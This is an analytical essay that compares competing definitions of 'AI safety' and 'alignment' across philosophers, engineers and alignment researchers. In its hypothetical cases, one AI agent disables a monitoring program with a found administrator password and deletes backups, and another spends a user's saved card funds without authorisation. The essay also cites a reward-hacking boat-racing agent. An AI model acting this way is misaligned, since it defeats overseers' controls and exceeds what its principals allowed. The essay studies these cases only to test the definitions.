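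Shared venues would have to change established research habits. In the Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh study, only 59 papers really brought the two fields together, and these were mostly about values and governance. None dealt with robustness against attacks, which about a fifth of the disengaged papers addressed. The technical exchange that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend is therefore the kind that happens least. The existing links also depend on a few people. Roytburg and Miller found that just 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, and that removing the most connected authors left the two communities even further apart. They too want the communities to integrate, through joint research programmes and shared venues, which could both begin before anyone agreed on what "AI safety" means.

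## Narrower definitions and replacement words

Harding and Kirk-Giannini put biased lending and human extinction in the same field, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they need different names. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) quotes him as wanting one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He argues that the risks are different and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently.

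### Safety as survival

The two problems call for different work. A bank can audit last year's loans, compensate the people it wrongly refused and correct its system. Nobody could do any of this after an extinction, so researchers have to find the fault before it does any damage. Someone who is good at the first kind of work may have little to offer on the second, and a funder may not notice this if both go by the same name.

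However, this is an argument for having two names, and it doesn't settle which project should keep "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept all of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking about the two projects separately and still use "AI safety" for the whole field, just as "medicine" covers both dentistry and oncology.

Yudkowsky also guesses that people who work on bias are broadening every term for preventing extinction in order to stop that work. Albergotti reports no evidence for this, and it does not fit Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who would put preventing catastrophe first if that turned out to prevent the most harm. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always had a broad meaning and that the British government's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. Albergotti writes that, for most of the previous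 decade, it was the informal term of a small group worried about catastrophe. Nelson and Albergotti may each be right about how a different group used the term.

Yudkowsky's other response was a new word, "AI notkilleveryoneism". According to Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), people who feared extinction first called themselves AI safety advocates, then switched to "AI alignment" when groups with smaller worries took up the first name. They lost the second name too, and Yudkowsky wanted one that nobody could take over. Landau-Taylor is hostile to the movement, which he thinks has sped up the technology it fears. His account also conflicts with Krueger's in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, in which the same community broadened the meaning of "safety" to gain respectability.

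The word "notkilleveryoneism" is hard to co-opt, since no company could plausibly use it to describe a hate-speech filter. But its jokey tone makes it awkward to use in a grant application, and Landau-Taylor says that it failed to catch on even among the people it was meant for. A post on MIRI's website (2023) about "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)" problems still included the older term in brackets.

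The word's literal meaning is also a problem. Someone might expect a hostile AI to kill a billion people but think it unlikely to kill everyone, perhaps because it would care slightly about humans or have some reason to keep a few alive. The word would misdescribe her fear, and she would mislead people by campaigning under it. Unlike "existential safety", it also leaves out a future in which everybody survives but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs.

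Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2022), questions whether safety is the right goal in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, a forum post from the same circle. He calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets the bar this low because he thinks nearly all of the difficulty lies in reaching it. He also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to end the danger from other AGIs, since a system too weak to do anything is already safe but solves nothing. He thinks a team that managed both would have solved most of the alignment problem and could then reduce the risk much further without great difficulty.

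Soares says the goal is to use AI to make the long-term future go extremely well without slaughtering everyone along the way, not to prevent all harms from AI. Ordinary engineers do not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and he would drop the label "AI safety" if it led researchers to build harmless but useless machines. A commenter called Linch gave permanent economic stagnation as an example of how the two goals can conflict, since it would prevent an AI disaster but still be very bad in the long run.

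Another commenter, ThomasW, defended the word "safety". He argued that everyone wants AI to produce good outcomes, so researchers who hear that phrase will take it to mean whatever they already favour, from faster progress to fairer image labels. "Safety" at least brings to mind systems that do harm their makers did not intend, which makes it easy to explain extinction as an extreme hazard. This is a convincing argument about names, because a field's name is mostly for outsiders. Soares is probably right about goals, but someone who believes that safety isn't everything can still use the word for the part of the work that concerns it.

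Soares's threshold works better as a claim about difficulty than as a definition. David Johnston asked in the comments whether the 50 per cent should be Soares's own estimate or that of a hypothetical person who knows as much about the AGI's consequences as is practical. An AGI that is certain to kill 900 million people would also count as safe under a literal reading, because the toll never passes a billion. Soares can't have meant that, but a regulator would need a definition without such gaps.

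Limiting safety to extinction or something close to it makes the field's purpose very clear but leaves many ordinary accidents without a name. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) uses "AI safety" mainly for existential risk and "AI ethics" for present-day concerns such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use. A self-driving car hitting a cyclist is not an existential risk, and it would be strange to call the crash an ethics problem. Yet crashes are among the first things most people would think of if asked whether a machine was safe.

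### Safety as acceptable risk

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) adapts a long-standing engineering definition of safety to AI as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Habli, who works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, explains almost every word of the definition.

He uses "AI" to mean machines that perform functions we associate with human intelligence. Two features of these machines make the usual safety checks harder. Developers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so testers do not know precisely what to test for. The models are also opaque, so nobody can easily trace how they reached a particular output.

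"Use" means safety is a property of the whole system in its setting. A program that reads scans may be safe in a hospital where doctors have time to check its work and unsafe in one that bought it because it was short of staff. "Caused" is similarly broad. An AI that steers a car can cause harm directly, while one that advises a doctor can cause it indirectly. The cause may also include the work of the people who collected the training data.

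"Harm" includes psychological harm as well as the physical damage that system safety has always covered. Habli also accepts the wider list now common in discussions of AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. However, he wants to keep the specialist methods that engineers developed for physical and psychological harm. He treats unintended harm as a safety incident and malicious harm as a security event. Some intended harm is neither, as when a surgeon cuts a patient for a good reason.

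"Risk" is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on who bears it and what they get in return, which Habli calls a social rather than technical matter. "Freedom from" such risk is never certain, so engineers express their confidence in it through a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence and assumptions behind the claim that a system is safe enough.

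So Habli's definition covers a broad range of harms, but it is narrower than harm reduction because it sets a condition that the use of a system can meet or fail to meet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini classify research by its aim, so any project that aims to reduce harm counts as safety research, however little harm remains. A project that aimed to halve the deaths from a system would qualify even if the system stayed unsafe by Habli's definition. A system could also meet Habli's condition while engineers still knew how to prevent some of the harm it does. A person could hold both definitions, because one classifies research and the other classifies the use of systems.

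A system can be safe in Habli's sense and still hurt people. For example, a hypothetical hospital group scans the heads of 100,000 patients a year for bleeding in the brain. It is considering an AI system that marks the urgent scans, and to test it, doctors read the same 100,000 scans with and without its help.

| Result per 100,000 scans | Doctors alone | Doctors with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds at the main hospital | 24 | 8 |
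| Missed bleeds at a rural branch with an older scanner | 6 | 10 |
| All missed bleeds | 30 | 18 |
| False alarms, each followed by an unnecessary second scan | 500 | 1,500 |

Doctors missed 18 bleeds with the AI, including five they had caught without it. The system would therefore harm about five people a year who would otherwise have been fine. It would be safe if the hospital group, its regulator and patient representatives had agreed to accept up to 20 missed bleeds a year, but unsafe if they had agreed on 15, even though the system and its record would be the same. They could not determine the limit from measurements of the system alone.

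Calculating risk also involves a value judgement. If a missed bleed is as bad as 100 false alarms, the AI reduces the total harm from the equivalent of 3,500 false alarms to 3,300. If it is only as bad as 50, the AI raises the total from 2,000 to 2,400. Patients at the rural branch, who do worse with the AI on either count of missed bleeds, could reasonably reject an arrangement that suits everyone else. Habli therefore wants the people who face a risk, or representatives they trust, to help decide whether it is acceptable. He also warns against using doctors' past performance as the main benchmark, because it may be a poor guide in new situations.

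The chatbot company from the earlier example would find this harder than the hospital does, because the hospital knows what its system is for. Habli points out that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and without one it is difficult to say how likely a given harm is. To call the chatbot safe in Habli's sense, the head of moderation would have to say how much abuse is acceptable, to whom, and in what settings. The novelist could then object to a particular limit, which would be more useful than their argument about the word.

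Habli complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats", but his definition doesn't exclude them, since even a small chance of extinction may be unacceptable. Soares's definition also sets a limit on risk, but hardly any group of patients would agree to that limit. Habli's approach lacks a practical way for everyone who might die to help set the limit.

His definition makes "safe" precise enough for a hospital or regulator to apply, if somebody states the limit. But a reader then learns nothing about the five patients from the word "safe". Engineers call the remaining risk "residual risk", a term few patients would know, and a company that advertises its product as safe has little reason to explain it.

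### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, would rather replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he accepts that AI has harmful uses, including deepfake pornography, misinformation and addictive products, and wants to stop them. But he objects to the suggestion that the technology itself can be unsafe. Nobody talks about "laptop safety", he says, because whether a laptop does harm depends on what a person does with it. He argues that AI is also a general-purpose technology, so we should talk about responsible and irresponsible applications of it.

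Ng concedes that some things are unsafe in themselves. An unsafe aeroplane is likely to have a mishap even with an attentive and skilled pilot. This is a good test, and some AI systems would fail it. If a careful doctor asks a model about a drug and it invents a dose, the fault is in how the developers built the model. Ng's own list of harmful applications includes "potentially unsafe medical diagnoses". Laptops are also an imperfect example, since manufacturers have recalled some whose batteries could catch fire.

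Habli agrees with Ng that a tool can be safe in one use and dangerous in another, but he keeps the word "safety". The premise therefore doesn't require anyone to give up the word, and at most requires them to say which use they mean.

The rest of Ng's case is about the effects he hopes the new term will have. He thinks the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England slowed European AI by wasting time on science-fiction fears, and that talking about responsibility instead would speed up AI's benefits. A definition can legitimately serve that purpose, but the argument will persuade only people who already share his view of the danger.

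Only people can be responsible or irresponsible, so the term "responsible AI" usefully draws attention to the choices of builders and users. It works less well for harm that is nobody's fault. A careful team can test a system thoroughly and release it for a sensible purpose, and it can still fail in a way no one expected. People would then need another word for what was wrong with the system, because the team acted responsibly.

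### Separating safety from security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) keeps the word "safety" but excludes deliberate attacks from its meaning. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. This covers biased diagnoses, an AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the existential risk that such goals might create. The paper defines AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or tricking it into ignoring its rules.

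Lin and colleagues explain the difference between accidents and attacks with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise changes a letter, Bob's own calculation will probably give a different number, alerting him to the error. But Eve, who alters the message on purpose, can calculate a new checksum to match. To prevent this, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Accidents and attacks therefore need different tools, and they argue that funders and regulators who confuse the two will pay for the wrong ones.

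To test the split, suppose a company tells an AI agent to make its website faster. The agent works out that the nightly backups are slowing the server, and tries to delete them. A monitoring program blocks it. The agent then finds an administrator's password in an old file, switches off the monitor and deletes the backups. No outsider was involved, and nobody at the company wanted this.

Lin and colleagues would count the damage as a safety failure, because it came from a misaligned objective and not from an attack. But the company could have prevented it by controlling access to passwords, which they list among the tools of security. Their examples of adversaries are hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders, all of them people or groups of people. If the agent is also an adversary, because it deliberately got round a defence, the incident is a security failure. Much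 of what people fear from advanced AI would then also count as security, including some of the existential risks that Lin and colleagues assign to safety. If only someone with malice can be an adversary, the incident remains a safety failure, but the engineers still have to guard against the agent much as they would against a human adversary.

The checksum failed against Eve because she could respond to it. The agent responded to the monitor in the same way, but without malice. So when engineers choose a defence, it matters more whether something will look for a way around it than whether it is malicious.

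Plain misuse is also hard to classify as safety or security. A user might ask a chatbot for help writing a virus and get it without tricking a filter. This user meant harm but did not attack the system. Lin and colleagues' table of applications lists avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing the intentional misuse of chatbots to produce malicious code under security, so this request could go under either.

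They admit that the two overlap. Someone who hijacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that is too trusting is easier to manipulate. They recommend that organisations manage both kinds of risk together. The distinction helps explain how a particular harm came about and decide which specialists to call first, but it would be a poor basis for dividing up institutions. An agency that called its subject "AI security" and took this definition literally would not be responsible for the deleted backups.

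### One name for too many jobs

Albergotti himself objects that the broad meaning gives one field too many jobs. He compares it to asking the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that protects people from physical harm at work, to also prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check that every product is safe and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession could manage all of that, and he thinks people are asking for something similar when they extend "AI safety". He notes that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. He also says the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures are. If one label covers both jobs, a political dispute about the pictures can damage efforts to prevent bioweapons.

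John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher, made a related complaint about the declaration that governments signed at the Bletchley summit. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), he says it stretches "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". He had some sympathy with this broader meaning because he thought the earlier focus on existential risk was too restrictive. But a government that agrees to make AI safe in this sense has committed to very little that is specific, and he says the hard work of turning the values into regulation still lies ahead.

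The text only partly supports him. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, mentions human rights and the Sustainable Development Goals, but mostly as things that AI could help to achieve, alongside the need for AI to be safe. In its list of issues that governments must address, "safety" appears alongside fairness, privacy and accountability. It then says that "particular safety risks" arise from the most capable models, naming cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. However, its opening calls for AI that is safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which does combine safety with other values. Brent Mittelstadt, commenting on the same Oxford page, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. The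 summit drew both complaints, which suggests that the signatories had not settled on a meaning.

The OSHA comparison shows that one agency should not do everything, but Albergotti concludes from it that one word should not cover everything, which is a different claim. The word "health" covers surgery, clean water and psychotherapy, and nobody expects the same people to provide all three. The United States has other agencies for workplace discrimination, product safety and pollution, and each has a name that roughly describes its work.

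The best reply to the overload objection is therefore to keep the broad term and name its parts. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, half suggests this to Albergotti. He says people who are worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes", and he guesses that "safety" has stretched about as far as it can before people start adding adjectives. Some people already do, as in "existential safety". A government could fund existential safety, medical AI safety and work on discrimination as separate programmes with separate experts. Each would have its own name, as Yudkowsky wants, and "AI safety" would still cover all of them.

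There are some practical reasons to keep different risks under one definition. Before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged governments to define AI safety broadly and argued that attention to some risks need not come at the expense of others. Testing systems before release and holding their makers accountable are likely to help with many risks, so a government that introduces these measures for one risk can use them for others. The argument is weaker for more specialized measures, since a test for bias doesn't measure whether a model can help design a virus.

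Häggström considers whether AI safety and AI ethics compete for a fixed pool of attention and money, or whether interest in one could enlarge the pool for both. He cites a study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after existential risk became big news in spring 2023, though the release of GPT-4 at about the same time could explain much of the gain. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support work on AI ethics. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mainly with existential safety, calls none of this conclusive. Both studies looked at whether worry about extinction harms work on ethics, whereas Yudkowsky fears that attention to ethics harms work on preventing extinction.

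Naming the parts works best in documents that people read closely, such as laws and calls for grant applications. It works less well in headlines and speeches, where people tend to drop adjectives. According to Krueger, people already shorten "existential safety" to "AI safety". If a minister announced £50 million for "AI safety", one listener might expect research on extinction and another fairer loans. The department could spend all the money on either and still keep the minister's promise.

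## Proposals to redefine alignment

"Alignment" sounds more precise than "safety", but it leaves even more unspecified because it describes a relation. A shelf can be aligned with the floor or the ceiling, which may not be parallel in an old house, and someone has to judge whether it is straight enough. A full definition of AI alignment therefore has to state what is aligned, with what, and by whose judgement.

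People often call an AI system aligned without saying what it is aligned with or who judges. If a company's head of moderation says that its chatbot is aligned, this probably means that the company's own testers judge its answers to follow the company's rules. A novelist could reply that the chatbot isn't aligned with her. The two claims would not contradict each other, because they are about alignment with different things.

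An invented case makes the definitions easier to compare. Maya has a flight on 14 June and an expired passport. She asks an AI agent to fill in the renewal form and show it to her before sending it. The agent works out that the ordinary service will take too long. It finds her card details saved in the browser and pays £90 for the fast service without her authorisation. It then sends the form and tells her what it has done. The passport arrives in time, nobody else loses anything, and Maya is delighted.

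### Trying to do what someone wants

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, proposed an influential narrow definition in 2018. He called an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do.

Like Krueger's strict sense of the word, this definition concerns motives and not ability. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples for its operator because it thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted. An aligned AI would also try to handle its uncertainty as she would like. It would decide whether to ask her about the fruit by considering how much she cares, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be.

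Maya's agent is therefore aligned if it sincerely concluded that she would rather it pay than interrupt her, even if it was wrong and she was furious. It is misaligned if it paid despite knowing that she would want to be asked. The agent acts the same way in both cases, so Maya could not tell from the payment alone whether it was aligned.

Christiano admits the definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI, and he warns against assuming that a system's motive is whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. He thinks "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

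He drew the line there to separate the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out what the right thing is. He thought the first was more urgent and needed different techniques. Supporters of this division add that a well-meaning AI may make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction than a capable AI with other aims.

Some of Christiano's colleagues objected that his definition excludes equally urgent problems, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI that sincerely wants to help could give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can develop, or persuade them with a mistaken moral argument. The critics also worried that anyone who heard "alignment is the most urgent problem" would absorb Christiano's priorities along with his definition. He agreed that it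 was bad to use a definition to settle implicitly which research matters, and that he shouldn't have offered lesser urgency as a reason for leaving problems out. But he still wanted a name for the narrower problem, whether or not that name was "alignment". Many writers now call his version "intent alignment" and use "outcome alignment" to mean that an AI's effects are good.

The definition does not distinguish an AI that tries to do what its operator wants because it shares the operator's aims from one that does so because it gets something in return. The second kind may stop cooperating when the arrangement no longer benefits it. The definition also leaves out everyone except the operator. If a café owner wants a hundred false reviews of a rival, an AI that does its best to write them is aligned with him under this definition. Most later proposals would not call that AI aligned.

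### Six possible targets

Researchers who agree that AI should be aligned often disagree, without noticing, about what it should be aligned with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at Google DeepMind, points out that the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about the purpose "we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles refer to "human values", and the researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues wrote about the user's "intentions". Gabriel distinguishes six targets and finds a problem with each. The last column of the table applies these targets to Maya's agent.

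| The AI does | A problem that Gabriel raises | Maya's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What I instruct it to do | It may take me too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold | Misaligned: she told it to show her the form first |
| What I intend it to do | I may intend something foolish or harmful | Unclear: she intended to catch her flight, but also to check the form |
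| What my behaviour reveals I prefer | My behaviour fits many different sets of preferences, and some of my choices harm me | Aligned, if she usually pays extra for speed |
| What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, well-informed person can still want to hurt someone | Aligned: she would have agreed |
| What is best for me, objectively speaking | Stealing might be good for me, but I am not entitled to do it | Aligned, if catching the flight is worth more to her than £90 |
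| What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Somebody has to choose the values | Misaligned, if those values forbid spending people's money without their consent |

Following instructions too literally is a problem in real systems as well as in fables. Gabriel describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its trainers rewarded it for its score, so it circled collecting points and never finished the race.

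The choice between preferences and well-being also affects what an AI does. Suppose a cleaner who has never had sick pay asks an AI to draft her new contract. She doesn't mention sick pay, because it hasn't occurred to her that she could have it. An AI that learns from her past choices will leave it out, while one that aims at her well-being will suggest it. Gabriel takes this problem from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities often come to accept having little.

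Gabriel prefers the last target, mainly because moral principles can combine the others. Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they would harm somebody else. An AI that followed it would help the café owner advertise his cakes but would refuse to write the false reviews. Principles can also protect animals or people not yet born, who give no instructions and reveal no preferences to the AI.

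He also doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and then add whatever values society chooses. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, which fits a moral theory about maximising happiness quite well. It may fit badly with rights, since an agent should respect a right even when violating it would bring a higher total. If so, the training method already limits which values society can choose, and Christiano's two problems are harder to separate than he hoped.

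An AI cannot find the right values just by studying people, because what people do and believe may be wrong. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find a fair way to choose principles for people who will continue to disagree about morality. This makes the question of who judges part of the definition of alignment.

### Treating everyone's claims fairly

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, turn this conclusion into a definition. They reject two popular targets for alignment, human intentions and the formula that an assistant should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives an AI enough guidance when it works in many domains and affects several parties. They also think the usual justification for these targets is the wrong kind, because it neglects public justification, roughly the demand for reasons that people with different moral views could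 accept. Gabriel and Keeling hold that the right target is a set of principles that fair processes have produced.

An earlier report that Gabriel wrote with many colleagues, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), explains what this involves. It describes a relationship between four parties: the AI, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours

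- itself over the user or over society, for example by manipulating the user to serve its own goals;
- the user over society, for example by helping him to dominate other people;
- the developer over the user or over society, for example by taking undue risks for profit;
- society over the user, for example by limiting her freedom too much for the sake of national security.

It is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, as when it breaks. The well-meaning medical assistant that recommended a lethal dose is therefore misaligned under this definition, although it is aligned under Christiano's.

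The novelist could cite the last item in the list and complain that the chatbot favours society at her expense by refusing to write her insult. The head of moderation would reply that the limit is proportionate, and the definition does not settle which of them is right. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* refers such questions to principles that society has chosen through fair deliberation, so the two would have to wait for those principles or argue about what they should be.

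Maya's agent passes every test in the list because it favoured no party at another's expense. Someone could object that Maya lost control over her own money, but they would have to count this as a harm even though Maya doesn't mind. According to the report, avoiding all these failures is necessary for alignment but may not be enough. A fair process might well produce a rule that agents must ask before they spend, but until it does, this definition doesn't settle whether the payment was aligned.

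The definition is also very broad. If an unfair or badly made product counts as misaligned, "alignment" covers much of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini include in AI safety, and the term becomes less useful for diagnosing problems. An engineer who learns that a hospital's system is misaligned still doesn't know whether it has the wrong goal, lacks some medical facts or belongs to a company with bad incentives, and each of these needs a different remedy. She would at least know where to start if "misaligned" had Christiano's narrower meaning.

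Fair processes may also be hard to find. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine three leading methods: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback, and "constitutional AI", in which developers train a model to follow written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to believe a model's controversial answers or makes those answers politically legitimate. If they are right, these methods could not make a model aligned in Gabriel and Keeling's sense on the most divisive questions.

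### The standards of a role

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that people should negotiate what AI is aligned with, but they want different standards for AI systems that do different jobs. They mainly argue against the "preferentist" approach, under which an AI counts as aligned if it satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible.

Researchers who take this approach have to infer preferences from choices. They often assume that

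$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

where P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is how much value she can expect from it, and β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If β is very large, she almost always picks the best option.

Suppose Maya chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1, tea is worth one unit more to her than coffee, and if β is 2, only half a unit more. If β is −1, she prefers coffee but tends to pick the drink she likes less. Her choices fit all three explanations equally well. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the absurd ones.

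Tan and colleagues' deeper objection is that preferences are not basic, a problem that better statistics would not solve. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, borrow some from those around them, and change them as they learn. They also face choices in which neither option seems better. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what matters to someone, but a poor final target for alignment. Tan and colleagues propose that an AI should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, even if its passenger would prefer to speed, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

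They suggest that a good assistant admits what it doesn't know about a person, puts her considered values ahead of a passing request, respects other people, and leaves hard choices to her. If a woman cannot decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ill father, an AI that aims to satisfy her preferences tries to work out which option she prefers, and an AI that aims at her well-being tries to work out which is better for her. A good assistant helps her understand both options without taking a side.

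Tan and colleagues argue that developers already train models roughly to meet standards for a good answer, but wrongly describe this as alignment with preferences. When annotators compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally like to receive. In Haslanger's terms, alignment with preferences is the manifest concept, and alignment with standards for a good answer is the operative concept, the one developers apply in practice.

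Their argument about groups is similar. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under certain assumptions about rationality, an AI that respects every unanimous preference must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Suppose 90 readers would each gain one unit of benefit from a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and the ten writers who hold the copyrights would each lose five. If everyone's gains and losses are weighted equally, the total rises by 40, so the AI should reproduce the stories. Tan and colleagues think it might be right to give copyright holders a veto, since they could reasonably reject a rule that let everyone else outvote them. The researchers also doubt that people could ever agree on how to weigh all of humanity's preferences, but think people might agree on some limits for each kind of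 system.

By these standards, Maya's agent is misaligned. A good human assistant without permission to spend her money would have messaged her first, and the agent had time to do the same. The case would be less clear if Maya had been unreachable on a mountain an hour before the application deadline. Experienced assistants might disagree about what to do, and some have much more freedom than others, so the ideal of a good assistant needs to be specified in much more detail.

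There are also roles that nobody should perform well, such as that of a casino host who keeps gamblers at the table. Tan and colleagues can reply that everyone with a stake in a role should help set its standards, including the gamblers and presumably their families. But where these people do not reach an agreement, Tan and colleagues propose relying on the norms people would hypothetically agree on. Someone then has to decide what those norms are, and a casino's owner and a gambler's wife would probably decide differently.

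### What the developer owes the user

In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) asks whether the developer's choices, rather than its AI, are aligned with what the developer owes its users. He starts from one of Gabriel and Keeling's categories, in which an AI advances the developer's interests at the user's expense, and reports their observation that standard accounts of alignment have tended to overlook it.

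Lange compares the developers of long-term AI assistants to trustees and other fiduciaries, people who look after someone else's interests and have special duties as a result. Developers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users come to rely on it and cannot check whether it is working for them. He admits that control over someone's interests isn't enough to create these duties, since employers have a lot of control over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The duties come from undertaking to act for the other person, which Lange argues developers do when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned and to invite people to depend on it.

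If Lange is right, companies owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A company could breach these duties without harming anyone. For example, it might test two versions of a companion app and keep the one that people open more often, which by luck is also better for them. Under a definition based only on what users want or how they fare, the company would have done nothing wrong. Lange would see a possible conflict of loyalty, because the company based a decision about its users on what was good for business.

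A company might object that its terms of service promise nothing of the kind. Lange replies that the law typically recognises such undertakings even when a contract disclaims them. This may be true of advisers and trustees, but that wouldn't show that a chatbot's friendly tone amounts to an undertaking. Scholars also still dispute an older proposal to treat digital companies as fiduciaries for people's information. Lange's account may not apply to models that people download and run themselves.

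If Maya used the agent just once, the duties Lange describes would probably not arise, because they depend on reliance that builds up over time. If she had used it for months, he would ask the developer questions such as whether it had told her the agent could use her saved card. These are good questions, but they are mostly about who is responsible for the payment and don't replace a standard for judging what the agent did.

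Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such a standard would still need interpretation. The principle "respect the user's wishes" does not settle Maya's case, because she wanted both to travel on time and to see the form. Razeghi cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the data used to train models on human preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) introduces the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom this gives the people who label the data.

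Razeghi concludes that auditors who check a fixed collection of answers can miss failures, because a model's interpretation of its principles may show only in the answers it produces in use. Someone who reviewed a thousand stored examples of form-filling would learn nothing about how the model handles saved cards if none of the examples involved one.

### Whether "alignment" is an empty signifier

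Because alignment has so many definitions, people can support it without agreeing on what it means. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare the word to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term without a fixed referent that groups with different aims can rally around. "Change" works this way as a campaign slogan, since voters who want higher taxes and voters who want lower ones can both support it. Laclau distinguished empty signifiers from floating ones, whose meaning varies with context. He thought empty signifiers had more to do with power, because a group that gives one its own meaning can present its particular aims as everybody's.

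Kirk and colleagues argue that the same can happen with phrases such as "aligned with human values". Hardly anyone objects to the phrase, but when a developer turns it into training data, someone must choose which behaviour to measure and who measures it. The resulting model can reflect the preferences of an American company and its contractors but still be described as aligned with human values.

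Calling alignment "empty" is probably too strong. "North of" has a clear meaning, even though you have to name a place to use it. Kirk and colleagues also accept that people disagree about alignment mostly at the margins, and that annotators probably need no instructions to know that a model should not seek to harm life. The political half of the comparison is more convincing, because a company that calls its model aligned without saying with what lets listeners assume whatever they hope for.

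Their remedy is a framework for describing alignment datasets. It has two parts. The dimensions of behaviour that a dataset covers can be broad, such as which answer is better, or specific, such as honesty. The definitions of those dimensions can be prescriptive, with detailed guidelines that impose one interpretation, or descriptive, which leaves the interpretation to each annotator. Under prescriptive definitions, disagreement between annotators is an error to reduce. Under descriptive ones, it may be exactly what the researchers want to study. Kirk and colleagues give examples of all four combinations:

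- Broad and prescriptive: Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators which summary of a text was best, but also told them in detail what makes a summary good.
- Specific and prescriptive: Thoppilan and colleagues asked for judgements of named qualities, including safety, which they defined by objectives based on Google's AI principles.
- Broad and descriptive: Zheng and colleagues let internet users compare answers from different models and say which was better, without defining "better".
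- Specific and descriptive: Ganguli and colleagues asked people to provoke harmful answers from a model, and deliberately let them decide what "harmful" meant.

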